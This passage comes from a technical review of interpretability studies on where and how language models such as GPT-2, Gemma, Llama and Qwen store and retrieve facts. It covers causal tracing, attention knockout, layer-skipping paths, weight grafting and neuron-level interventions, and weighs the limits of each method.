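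The map also depends on which tokens the researchers damage. *Relation Also Knows* (2024) traced the relation instead of the subject in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The decisive position moved to the last token of the relation, where the most active MLP layers were either early or middle-to-late in the network. This is expected because restoring a state can only help if it contains something the damage removed. Tracing that adds noise to the subject will therefore favour the places that process the subject.

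### The causal traces of Gemma-2 and Gemma-3

In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) traced Gemma-2 2B to prepare for a method that compares feature graphs before and after an edit. They followed Meng and colleagues closely, adding noise to the subject, restoring single residual stream vectors or groups of ten MLP or attention outputs, and running the severing test. They chose to edit layers 3 to 10 because severing the MLP layers there reduced the indirect effect much more than severing the attention layers. They made the edits with MEMIT, a successor to ROME from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) that spreads each change over several MLP layers.

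Layers 3 to 10 lie in the first 42% of Gemma-2 2B. The MLP peak in GPT-2 XL was a little over a third of the way through the network, so the two models look broadly similar. The trace is the most direct evidence of its kind that Gemma-2's MLP layers contribute at the subject's position. Gemma-2's second normalisation does not complicate the trace, because restoring a layer's whole output also restores its normalised version exactly.

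The boundaries of the band are much less certain. Severing the MLP layers after restoring layer 3 affects every MLP layer above it, so a large loss there does not show that layer 3 itself is important. Likewise, a large loss at layer 10 means that some of the processing happens in higher layers. Ten layers are 38% of Gemma-2 2B, compared with 21% of GPT-2 XL, so restoring ten at a time locates the effect even less precisely in Gemma. Friedman and Song also relied on noise, which in GPT-2 XL produced a far stronger peak than swapping the subject did. They acknowledge that causal tracing does not reliably identify the best layer for overwriting a fact.

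The evidence for Gemma-3 12B comes from *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025), which investigates why many models that accept images recall fewer facts about something when shown a picture of it than when given its name. Gemma-3 12B, which was trained on text and images together, answered 40% of the questions correctly both from pictures and from names. LLaVA-1.5-7B, made by attaching an image encoder to an existing language model, answered 19% correctly from pictures, while the original language model answered 30% correctly from names.

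Venhoff and colleagues used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a restoration without carrying it out. For a layer's output at one token, the score is

$$a = \left|\sum_d g_d\,\big(h^{\text{clean}}_d - h^{\text{corrupted}}_d\big)\right|$$

where $d$ runs over the coordinates of the output and $g$ is the gradient of a measure of how far the corrupted run's predictions differ from the clean ones. The gradient indicates how the predictions would respond to a small change in each coordinate, and the bracket is the change that a restoration would make. One backward pass through the model provides the gradients for all layers and tokens, so there is no need for a separate run for each.

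They applied this to 100 questions that each model had answered correctly, adding noise to the tokens of the name or the image. In Gemma-3 12B, for both names and pictures, the scores were high in early MLP and attention layers at the subject's tokens, and in middle-to-late MLP and attention layers at the end of the prompt. For pictures, the LLaVA models had high scores only in the middle-to-late layers at the end of the prompt. Consistent with this, probes could identify the pictured object in every layer of Gemma-3 12B, but only from the middle or late layers onwards in the LLaVA models.

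These scores support the two-site account in a newer Gemma model, but they are weaker evidence than actual restorations. They use the gradient to approximate the output's response as linear, which may be inaccurate for a large change. Because the scores are absolute values, a layer that lowers the probability of the right answer can score as highly as one that raises it. Early attention also scored highly, so the result does not single out the MLP layers as the source of the fact.

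Venhoff and colleagues restored activations in the LLaVA models, using questions that the original language model answered correctly from a name but the LLaVA model answered wrongly from a picture. They copied the language model's early MLP outputs for the name into the LLaVA model. On average, this recovered 35% of the lost accuracy, compared with 16% when they copied the outputs to random positions. The early MLP outputs therefore contain something useful, but it could be the subject's identity, which the LLaVA models compute too late, rather than the requested fact. The 35% is also somewhat favourable because it comes from the range of layers that worked best.

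### Early attention in Qwen models

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, extended causal tracing to 17 GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, but no Gemma models. They used 100 facts that each model knew. In most GPT and Llama models, the strongest effects at the last subject token came from early MLP layers. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention layers also had large effects. Choe and colleagues conclude that the Qwen-based models hold many of their facts in early attention.

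Their own test does not support this. They severed the layers where the indirect effects were most concentrated and measured how much of the effect disappeared.

| Model | Loss after severing attention | Loss after severing MLP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0% | 84% |

Choe and colleagues argue that severing is too weak for attention because information can take other routes. They therefore set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token and counted how many of the 50 top-ranked tokens were related to the subject. Blocking early attention substantially reduced this count in Qwen-2.5 1.5B. But results varied within model families. Llama-3.2 3B also depended on early attention, and a 7B DeepSeek model built on Qwen gave inconsistent results.

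*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* had reported a similar pattern in GPT-J but drawn the opposite conclusion. Early attention had a strong effect at the last subject token, but severing attention made no difference. The paper's explanation is that early attention assembles the words of a name rather than recalling facts about the subject.

The severing test is a poor way to settle this. In the restored run, only the last subject token is clean. The earlier words of the name are still noisy, so attention can bring in only damaged information from them. Severing attention therefore removes little of value, even if it matters in the clean run. The zeroing experiment has the opposite problem. Without early attention, the model may be unable to identify a name at all, and related words would then disappear no matter where the facts are stored.

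Choe and colleagues' best reply is an experiment with 100 prompts whose subjects are a single token. Early attention still mattered more in the Qwen-based models than in GPT-2 XL. This counts against the simplest form of the explanation, that early attention matters because it assembles the subject's name from several tokens. But an attention head can also attend to its own position, so restoring its clean output would still identify the subject. Early attention does seem to matter more in Qwen models, although the tracing does not show that facts are stored there. Choe and colleagues found that none of MLP width, the number and type of attention heads, or vocabulary size explained the difference between families. It would be unsafe to assume that Gemma-2 resembles either group without tracing it directly.

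### From a layer to its parts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP layer with several smaller networks, called experts. A router selects a few of them for each token, and the layer adds up their outputs. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect of restoring such a layer comes from a single expert. They studied Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per token in each layer, and Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 2 of 8. For each model, they used one set of 128 facts to choose the layer and expert, and another 128 to measure the effects of restoring them.

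In Qwen3, restoring layer 44 of 48 at the last token of the prompt raised the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one by 0.90. Restoring the contribution of one expert in that layer, number 69, raised it by 0.46, about half as much. Inserting the same expert's contribution from a different fact changed it by −0.03 on average, so the effect was specific to the fact. However, restoring the expert's contribution never made the right answer the model's first choice.

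In Mixtral, by contrast, the effect came from a combination of experts. Restoring layer 19 raised the logit difference by 0.46, but the selected expert contributed only 0.10, less on average than the other active expert. The pair the router chose outperformed other pairs by 0.30.

Gemma-2 has no experts, but the output of each MLP layer is also a sum, taken over 9,216 neurons in the 2B model. Restoring the whole sum cannot show whether a few neurons or several thousand produced the effect. Lu and colleagues restored activations only at the last token of the prompt, so their results concern the late site. They state that their experiments do not identify where knowledge is stored.

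## Blocking, skipping and swapping layers to follow the fact's route

Causal tracing finds internal states that are enough to restore an answer, but it doesn't show which route the fact takes to the last token in an undamaged run. Later experiments interfere with that route by blocking attention between two positions, making the subject's vector skip layers, or changing the weights that process a single token.

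### Blocking attention to the last token

The name of the tower can reach "of" only through attention heads. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used this to find out when the transfer happens. Their method, attention knockout, stops the last token from attending to certain earlier tokens in certain layers. They set the attention scores of the blocked positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives those positions a weight of zero. The other weights must still sum to one, so they grow. If $B$ is the set of blocked positions, the new weights in that layer are

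$$A'_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{1 - \sum_{b \in B} A_{ib}} \qquad (j \notin B)$$

Suppose a head at "of" gives a weight of 0.6 to "Tower", 0.3 to the first token of the prompt and 0.1 to "of" itself. Blocking "Tower" raises the other two weights to 0.75 and 0.25. The knockout removes the head's input from "Tower", but it also increases the input from the other two tokens, which can change the answer too.

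Geva and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J using, for each model, about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly. They blocked nine consecutive layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because information that cannot cross in one layer may cross in the next. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking all the other earlier tokens, which they treat as the relation, reduced it by 35% to 45%. This second effect occurred in earlier layers, so the relation seems to reach the last token before the subject does. The order was the same whichever of the two came first in the prompt.

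*Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated the experiment with hand-marked relation tokens and found that the critical layers were much the same for English and non-English prompts.

A large drop is good evidence that information passes directly between the two positions in those layers. A small drop is harder to interpret, because the information may have crossed before the blocked layers or travelled through a token in between, such as "is", that had already attended to the subject.

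### Enrichment, propagation and extraction

Geva and colleagues then examined what the subject's vector contains when it is read. They projected the vector at the last subject token onto the vocabulary, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and counted how many, excluding common words, appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "armor". The share of related tokens rose through the layers to nearly 50%. The average embedding of the subject's tokens gave only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J, so the layers must have added most of this content or made it readable.

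To find where the related tokens come from, they set the outputs of ten consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token. Removing early MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL reduced the share of related tokens at layer 40 by about 88%, while removing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. This is the main evidence that MLP layers carry out subject enrichment. However, the measure counts any word related to the subject, whether or not it answers the question. The damaged model may also simply fail to recognise the name. The experiment in which Choe and colleagues removed early attention from Qwen models has the same weakness.

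To study the extraction step, Geva and colleagues examined each layer's output at the last position. They counted an extraction whenever the output's top vocabulary token was the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer extracted the answer for 68.2% of the prompts, and at least one MLP layer did so for 31.3%. When the last token could not attend to the subject, the figure for attention fell to 30.2%.

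At the moment of extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in a projection of the subject's vector but first in the output of the attention layer, so the heads were not simply passing on the vector's most prominent content. Geva and colleagues describe the last token's vector, which by then contains the relation, as a query that selects one attribute from the enriched subject. This selection depends on the earlier processing, since the extraction rate fell by up to 50% when they gave later attention layers the subject's vectors from an early layer.

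In their last experiment, Geva and colleagues tested whether attention heads also store facts. They applied each head's fixed matrix $W_{OV}$ to the embeddings of the subject's tokens and checked whether the answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens. At least one head passed for 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, the matches involved 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. They conclude that attention weights encode factual associations, not just MLP layers. The test is approximate, because in a real run a head reads the enriched vector rather than a raw embedding. It also counts a match from any token of the name, so some matches could reflect loose word associations.

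Attention's share of the extraction may depend on the language. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) found that attention dominates in English, as it does in GPT-2 XL, but that in most other languages MLP layers also extract the answer, sometimes when no attention layer has extracted it first.

Some evidence suggests that Gemma-2 also has extraction heads. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) lists two in the 2B model, head 5 of layer 18 and head 3 of layer 20, roughly three quarters of the way through the network. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, the first promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", and the second promotes "NBA" and "basketball". For the German town of Detmold, the first promotes "Westfalen", but also "Lancaster" and "Volkswagen". These examples fit the third step of the account, although a list of promoted tokens does not show how much the model's answers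 depend on the two heads.

### Several contributions that add up

In the three-step account, the relation determines which attribute the heads take from the subject. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found a much less selective process. They studied 106 prompts covering ten relations, mainly in Pythia-2.8B, and split each head's direct effect on the output by the position it came from. Leaving normalisation aside, what a head at position $i$ adds to the logit of token $t$ by reading position $j$ is

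$$A_{ij}\,(x_j W_{OV}) \cdot e_t$$

where $e_t$ is the output vector of token $t$. They called a head a subject head if, averaged over the prompts for a relation, its contribution to the right answer from the subject's tokens was more than ten times its contribution from the relation's tokens. Relation heads are the reverse, and mixed heads fall in between.

Subject heads extract attributes of the subject even when the question is about something else. One of them raises the score of "basketball" for the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads raise the scores of many answers of the right type, such as countries, almost regardless of the subject. MLP layers at the last position do this too, without favouring the correct answer. The correct answer scores highest because it is the one that the subject heads raise as well as the relation heads and MLP layers.

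An invented example for "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" shows how this can work.

| Contribution to the logit | France | Paris | Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Relation heads and MLP layers | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 5 | 3 | 2 |

If these were the only candidates, "France" would have a probability of about 84%. Without the second row it would tie with "Paris", and without the first row it would tie with "Belgium". Pythia's real ranking for this prompt has the same mixture, with "France" first, "Belgium" second and "Paris" third.

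Because recall is additive, blocking the relation's tokens removes both the query and the direct support that relation heads give to every country. The drop of 35% to 45% in the knockout results may therefore not come only from a failure to select the right attribute. Additive recall also means that a component can raise the logit of "France" without containing anything about the tower. Patching experiments supported this for relation heads, whose outputs did not depend meaningfully on the subject.

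Chughtai and colleagues found the same types of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, though preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. They did not measure how much each mechanism matters, and they describe the boundaries between the types as somewhat arbitrary.

### Skipping layers at the subject's position

Hochman and colleagues investigated how much processing the subject needs before the model can answer, which neither of the other studies determined. They used two operations, "lock" and "isolate", which they illustrate with the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

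The lock operation takes the vectors at "Angela Merkel" after some layer and copies them over the vectors at the same positions in every later layer. Later layers can still read these vectors but can no longer add anything to them. The researchers look for the earliest layer at which they can lock the vectors and the model still outputs "German", which is layer 9 in the illustration.

The isolate operation tests whether all the layers up to that point are necessary. It needs a second prompt of the same form and length but with a different answer, here "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", which gives "English". To test a path consisting of layers 4 and 8, the researchers do the following at the positions of the name:

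1. They feed Merkel's embeddings directly into layer 4.
2. They feed the output of layer 4 directly into layer 8.
3. They fill the layers in between, and those before layer 4, with activations from the Gates prompt.

If the model still answers "German", it did not need Merkel's name to pass through the other layers, because anything that later tokens read from those layers would have favoured "English".

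A search then builds a short path from the embeddings, taking the longest jump that preserves the answer at each step. In the illustration, jumping to layer 5 produces the wrong answer, "English", but jumping to layer 4 works, and the next jump leads to layer 8. The search ends when locking the latest output is enough to produce the right answer. The resulting path has no obviously dispensable layer, although an exhaustive search might find a shorter one.

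Hochman and colleagues ran the search on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36, using 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each model. Every prompt had a single-token answer that the model predicted correctly.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean layer at which the attribute is available | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Mean path length, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
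| Prompts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Mean last layer of the alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Mean length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |

Hochman and colleagues conclude that retrieval is distributed over several layers and often skips some of them. The evidence is stronger for distribution than for skipping. In both Llama and Qwen, the great majority of facts required more than one layer at the subject's position, but two thirds of the Llama paths skipped no layers. The paper numbers layers from zero, so the average Llama path used about 4.9 of the first 5.6 layers. Qwen paths used about 7 of the first 9.

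If locking works after layer 4, the fact is "available" only in the sense that later layers do not need to process the name any further at its own position. As with a restored state in causal tracing, the vector at that position may only identify Merkel, and later attention heads or MLP layers at the last position may supply "German". This would explain why the layers in the table are so early, even though the share of related tokens in GPT-2 XL kept rising far into the network.

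Further tests suggest that the model often uses more than the last state on the path. When the researchers gave the later layers this state but replaced the name with Gates in all earlier layers, Llama failed on 44.5% of the prompts and Qwen on 56.1%. In those cases, later tokens also needed information from earlier steps of the path. About 15% of all paths had to pass on correct information as early as layer 0. This information is more likely to be about who the subject is than about a specific attribute, which the model is unlikely to have retrieved so early.

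Hochman and colleagues also tested whether the model first forms a complete representation of the name. They inserted vectors from each path into a separate prompt designed to make the model describe an entity. The model produced the full name for 12.9% of the main paths in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. They infer that the model can recall a fact without first explicitly identifying the entity, but the vectors may represent the identity in a form that this prompt does not reveal.

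To find alternative paths, the researchers ran the same search without requiring it to finish by the layer where the attribute normally becomes available. These paths were longer and deeper. The extra depth is partly due to the search always choosing the longest available jump. When the researchers stopped filling the skipped layers with activations from the Gates prompt, the alternative paths ended even later, at layer 17.73 on average in Llama and 20.87 in Qwen, while the main paths barely changed. For about a third of the prompts in each model, they could join the start of the main path to the end of the alternative one and still get the right answer.

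An alternative path only has to differ from the main path, so the two can share layers. The result shows that other combinations of layers can retrieve the fact when an intervention forces the model to use them, but not that the model stores the fact twice. Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model uses these deeper layers for enrichment in a normal run or whether they are leftovers from training. However, their search probably misses many workable paths.

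They did not test a Gemma model, and nobody appears to have shown the result for Gemma-2. The large difference between Llama and Qwen makes it risky to guess what the paths would look like in Gemma-2. Each step on a path is a whole layer, so the search does not separate the MLP from attention.

### Swapping in finetuned weights

All these methods alter activations, which can make it hard to tell whether a component retrieves a fact or passes on something computed earlier. In *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by changing weights instead. The ICLR 2026 version is titled *Dynamic Weight Grafting*.

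They start with a pretrained model and a copy that they have finetuned, meaning trained further, on new facts. While the model processes a prompt, they choose for each token $t$ and each component $c$ which version of the weights to use:

$$\theta_c(t) = \begin{cases} \theta_c^{\text{pretrained}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 0 \\ \theta_c^{\text{finetuned}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 1 \end{cases}$$

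The researchers set the switch $\gamma_c(t)$. A grafted component still receives the output of the earlier layers. The new facts were not in the pretrained model's training data, so any success on them must come from the grafted weights.

Nief and colleagues generated 1,000 facts about invented films with real actors and turned each into about ten training texts. They finetuned Gemma 1.1 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, Pythia 2.8B and GPT-2 XL on these texts, then tested them with prompts such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". They counted an answer as correct if the co-star's first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

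All four models performed nearly as well as their fully finetuned versions when finetuned weights were used only at the first actor's name and the last token. Accuracy was close to zero when finetuned weights were used everywhere except those two places. So the new facts enter through one or both of two routes. In the enrichment route, the finetuned weights add the co-star while processing the first actor's name, and the pretrained weights can then extract it. In the recall route, the pretrained model, which has no information about the film, processes the name, and the finetuned weights supply the co-star at the last token.

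The recall route alone reached 53% in Gemma 1.1 2B, compared with 100% for the fully finetuned model. The enrichment route alone reached 28% in GPT-2 XL. Recall was much stronger in Gemma and Llama than in the other two models. But the top-five criterion is lenient. In two of the Gemma examples that Nief and colleagues print for the recall route, the correct name ranked fourth with a probability of 4.0% and fifth with a probability of 0.8%.

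To find which components recall the fact, they used a known limitation of language models, which is that training on "A starred with B" does not teach a model that B starred with A. They finetuned one model on a single order and another on both orders, so both learned the form of the task but only the second learned the reversed facts. They then moved parts of the second model into the first at the last token. In Gemma and Llama, moving the MLP layers and attention output matrices from the last quarter of the network recovered most of the performance. Leaving out the output matrices reduced accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama.

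This is direct evidence about storage, since the two models differ only in their weights. It shows that late layers at the end of the prompt can store a fact, which the three-step account does not predict. Geva and colleagues found that blocking attention did more harm than removing MLP layers. Nief and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Geva and colleagues' interventions delete earlier computation.

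However, these are new facts that the model learned from ten passes over repetitive templates. Each route alone became weaker when training used a lower learning rate and mixed in ordinary text. Each was also weaker when Gemma was finetuned on twenty Wikipedia articles about recent films, although the two positions together still recovered nearly all the performance. A model may distribute facts differently when it learns them gradually during pretraining. Gemma 1.1 2B is also older than Gemma-2 2B and has 18 layers instead of 26.

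### Why removing one component understates its role

If either of two routes is enough to produce an answer, removing only one doesn't change the answer. A researcher who tests each separately would conclude that neither matters, even though removing both would destroy the answer. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) calls this OR-gate redundancy and notes that it hides components from searches that work by damaging the model. Restoring one route at a time in a run where both are damaged would reveal each of them.

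Additive recall causes a similar error even when there is no spare route. Suppose three heads each add 2 to the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome", and nothing else separates the two. The probability of "Paris" is 99.8%. Removing one head leaves a difference of 4 and a probability of 98.2%, a loss of about 1.6 percentage points. The three separate losses add up to less than 5 points, but removing all three heads lowers the probability by almost 50. Measuring the logit difference avoids this problem because removing each head lowers it by exactly 2.

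Even the logit difference is misleading if the rest of the model compensates for the damage. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed single attention layers from a language model during factual recall and found that another layer compensated. They also found that late MLP layers normally lower the leading candidate's logit. If an attention layer contributes less to that logit, these MLP layers may lower it less, so the final logit falls by less than the lost contribution. This self-repair occurred even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might be expected to encourage backups.

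*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) attributes part of the compensation to a side effect of the final normalisation and part to small sets of neurons. To see the effect of normalisation, suppose the final vector has a coordinate of 6 in the direction that favours "Paris" and 8 in another direction, giving it a length of 10. Removing a head that contributed 2 to each coordinate leaves 4 and 6, with a length of about 7.2. If normalisation scales both vectors to a length of 10, the "Paris" coordinate falls from 6 to about 5.5 instead of 4.

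In Gemma-2, the second normalisation adds to this effect, because removing one of the eight heads in a layer of the 2B model usually enlarges the contributions of the other seven, much as silencing a neuron rescales the others in its layer. A small loss after removing a single head is therefore weak evidence that the head plays a small part.

One remedy is to remove the most important components first and then measure the others again, which can expose backups that showed no effect before. But as researchers remove more components, the model moves further from its normal operation, and it becomes harder to distinguish the loss of a fact from general damage.

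## Switching single neurons off and on

Restoring or removing whole MLP layers does not show which neurons matter. To find out, researchers fix the activations of chosen neurons during a run, either at zero to switch them off or at a higher value to strengthen them. Choosing the neurons is the hard part, because even a small model has tens of thousands, too many to test every combination.

### A few neurons per fact in BERT

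Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* that a handful of neurons expresses each fact. They studied BERT-base, an older model with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. BERT fills in a blank instead of continuing a text, so a typical prompt is "The capital of Ireland is ___". Dai and colleagues examined the neurons at the position of the blank.

They scored each neuron with a method called integrated gradients. Let $P(w)$ be the probability of the right answer when the neuron's activation is fixed at $w$, and let $\bar{w}$ be its normal activation. The score is

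$$\text{Attr} = \bar{w}\int_0^1 P'(\alpha\bar{w})\,d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, the neuron goes from off to its normal activation, and the integral adds up the resulting changes in probability. An ordinary gradient measures only the effect of a tiny change near the normal activation, so it can miss a neuron whose effect has levelled off. When only one neuron varies, the integral equals $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, the probability lost by switching that neuron off. If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.60 with the neuron on and 0.52 with it off, the score is 0.08. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps and reported an average of 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts. That is far too little time to vary 36,864 neurons separately, so they presumably scaled many at once, which would make the scores approximate.

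For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score. To remove neurons that respond to a particular wording, they then kept only those that passed for most of the differently worded prompts about the same fact. Across 27,738 facts, this left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. They adjusted the required share of prompts for each relation until the average lay between two and five, so 4.13 does not measure how many neurons a fact needs.

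They compared these "knowledge neurons" with a baseline that used each neuron's activation as its score.

| | Knowledge neurons | Baseline neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the answer's probability when set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change when doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |
| Neurons shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |

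The changes are relative, so an answer with a probability of 0.60 would fall to about 0.43 and would often still be the model's first choice. Some drop would be expected anyway, since the score selects the neurons whose removal lowers the probability most. The small overlap between relations doesn't prove that the neurons store facts. Two facts with different relations rarely have the same answer, so neurons that merely promote the word "Dublin" would also have little overlap with those for other facts.

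Dai and colleagues also measured activations on texts from the web. The neurons for a fact had an average activation of 0.485 on texts that contained both subject and answer, with the answer blanked out, and 0.019 on texts that contained only the subject. But in the second group the blank replaced a random word, so a neuron that helps to produce the answer would also have been inactive there. Their individual examples are more informative, because the neurons for Ireland's capital had an activation of 5.77 on "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland", but −0.30 on a text about enjoying the "Dublin experience" in Ireland's famed city. These neurons seem to respond to the relation, or to the words that usually express it.

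### The same method finds neurons for grammar

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* applied the same search to BERT's grammar. In "Carl cures those horses", the plural noun requires "those" instead of "that". The search found one neuron for 93% of the word pairs with "this" and 75% of the pairs with "that", and a second neuron for all pairs with "these" or "those". Grammatical number was about as localised as a typical factual relation by the measures Dai and colleagues had used, and its neurons lay in the same upper layers as those for facts.

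Switching off the plural neuron lowered the probability of "these" and "those", and also of "two", "both" and "several", which the search had not included. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which occurs more often with plural nouns but can go with a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". This suggests that the neuron does not track only the grammatical plural. The paper concludes that such neurons hold patterns of word co-occurrence, and that these patterns do not amount to knowledge of either grammar or facts.

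Whether a reliable association between "Ireland", "capital" and "Dublin" counts as knowledge depends partly on how knowledge is defined. The search finds a few neurons for many kinds of prediction, so finding four neurons for a fact is not evidence that the model has a special store for facts.

The interventions were also weak. Switching off the number neurons reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between the correct and incorrect form. For facts, the paper cites an evaluation on two larger models, where the knowledge-neuron method produced the intended new answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. The chosen neurons might make up only a small part of the mechanism, or other components might compensate for their loss, as happens when researchers remove attention heads. In either case, these neurons do not determine the answer by themselves.

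Dai and colleagues searched for neurons only at the blank, where BERT produces its answer, which further limits what their results can show about storage. The equivalent in Gemma-2 would be to search only the last token of the prompt and ignore the subject tokens, where causal tracing locates the effect of the early and middle MLP layers.

### How Pythia looks up an athlete's sport

Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind started at the subject instead. In *Fact Finding* (2023), a series of posts, they tried to work out how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They used 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. Each prompt began with an example about golf, to show the model that the answer should be a sport.

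An athlete's sport suits this purpose because each part of a name gives little information by itself, so the model has to combine "Michael" and "Jordan" before it can retrieve "basketball". The team divided the process into three steps and numbered the layers from zero.

1. Attention in layers 0 and 1 brings the parts of the name together at its last token.
2. The MLP layers from 2 to 6 turn the combined name into a vector from which a linear readout can tell the sport.
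3. Attention heads, above all head 20 of layer 16, carry the sport to the end of the prompt.

To test the third step, they replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a linear readout. They computed the readout from the weights of head 20 and the output vectors of the three sports, without any training. It classified 98% of the athletes correctly. When they applied the same readout to earlier layers at the last token of the name, its accuracy reached about 90% by layer 6.

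They then simplified the second step. They gave the model only the athlete's name and replaced the outputs of all attention layers from layer 2 onwards with their averages. Accuracy reached 94% with enough MLP layers included, and 85% when stopping at layer 6. Guessing among three sports would give about 33%. For two-token names, even the first step was little more than adding one vector for the first name and another for the surname.

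This is better evidence of storage than a causal trace, in which later layers could still supply the fact. Here the readout was one fixed linear map for all 1,500 athletes, so nothing after the MLP layers could look up an individual athlete. The sport was hard to read linearly before layer 2, so the MLP weights must be mostly responsible for linking names to sports. The boundary at layer 6 is somewhat arbitrary. The team says it could have stopped almost anywhere from layer 4 to layer 15, since accuracy rose steadily as it added layers. The sample may also include lucky guesses, which the 50% threshold reduces but does not rule out.

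After isolating five MLP layers that could do the lookup, the team tried to explain what the neurons in those layers do. It ruled out some simple hypotheses, but by its own account it mostly failed, and it did not find a readable algorithm.

An invented example shows why this is difficult. Suppose a neuron adds 1 for each of the names "Michael", "Tim", "Jordan" and "Duncan", subtracts 1 from the total, and fires if the result is positive. It fires for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, who both played basketball, and can write "basketball" for them. But it also fires for anyone called Tim Jordan. For the model to output "baseball" for a Tim Jordan who played baseball, other neurons have to outweigh this one. The layers together can then give the right sport for everyone, although no single neuron's activity matches a person or a sport. With thousands of names, a complete explanation may be hardly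 shorter than the list of weights.

There is also no rule connecting the names to the sports. They form a table of arbitrary pairs, which has no meaningful intermediate steps for a researcher to look for. A procedure such as addition does have such steps, and small groups of neurons sometimes perform them. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) mentions a set of 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that carries out base-10 addition, both for plain numbers and for months and weekdays.

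### Entity cells

Some names may nevertheless have a neuron of their own. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched for "entity cells", neurons that respond to one particular person, place or work. The title refers to an old idea in neuroscience that the brain might have a single cell for recognising one's grandmother. They tested 200 popular entities on seven models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama, Mistral and OpenLLaMA families, but did not test a Gemma model.

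Where Dai and colleagues reworded the same fact, Yona and colleagues varied the attribute and kept the entity, as in "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump". They recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name and standardised it to $z$, the number of standard deviations above the neuron's average on 399 generic prompts. They then ranked all neurons by a stability score:

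$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

A neuron with values of 8 and 10 on two prompts has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 81. A neuron with values of 4 and 20 has a higher mean, 12, but its standard deviation is 8, so it scores only 18. The score therefore favours neurons that respond both strongly and consistently. Using the score is risky with few prompts, and Yona and colleagues used two per entity. A neuron with values of 3.00 and 3.01 would score about 1,800 just because its two values happen to be close.

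In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for 99% of the entities. The ranking covered all layers, but the score may indirectly favour early ones, because activations there tend to vary less from prompt to prompt. The prompts differ in the words before the name, and in the first few layers attention has had little chance to carry information from those words to the name's position. Such a bias cannot be the whole explanation, since the top neurons in models outside the Qwen family were generally deeper and more spread out.

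To test whether recall depends on these neurons, Yona and colleagues multiplied a neuron's activation by a factor that they lowered from 1 to −3. When they applied a factor of −3 to the top neuron for Barack Obama (number 10,941 in layer 2), the model's recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123 on a normalised scale, while its recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 entities, the intervention substantially reduced recall of facts about that entity without destabilising the model.

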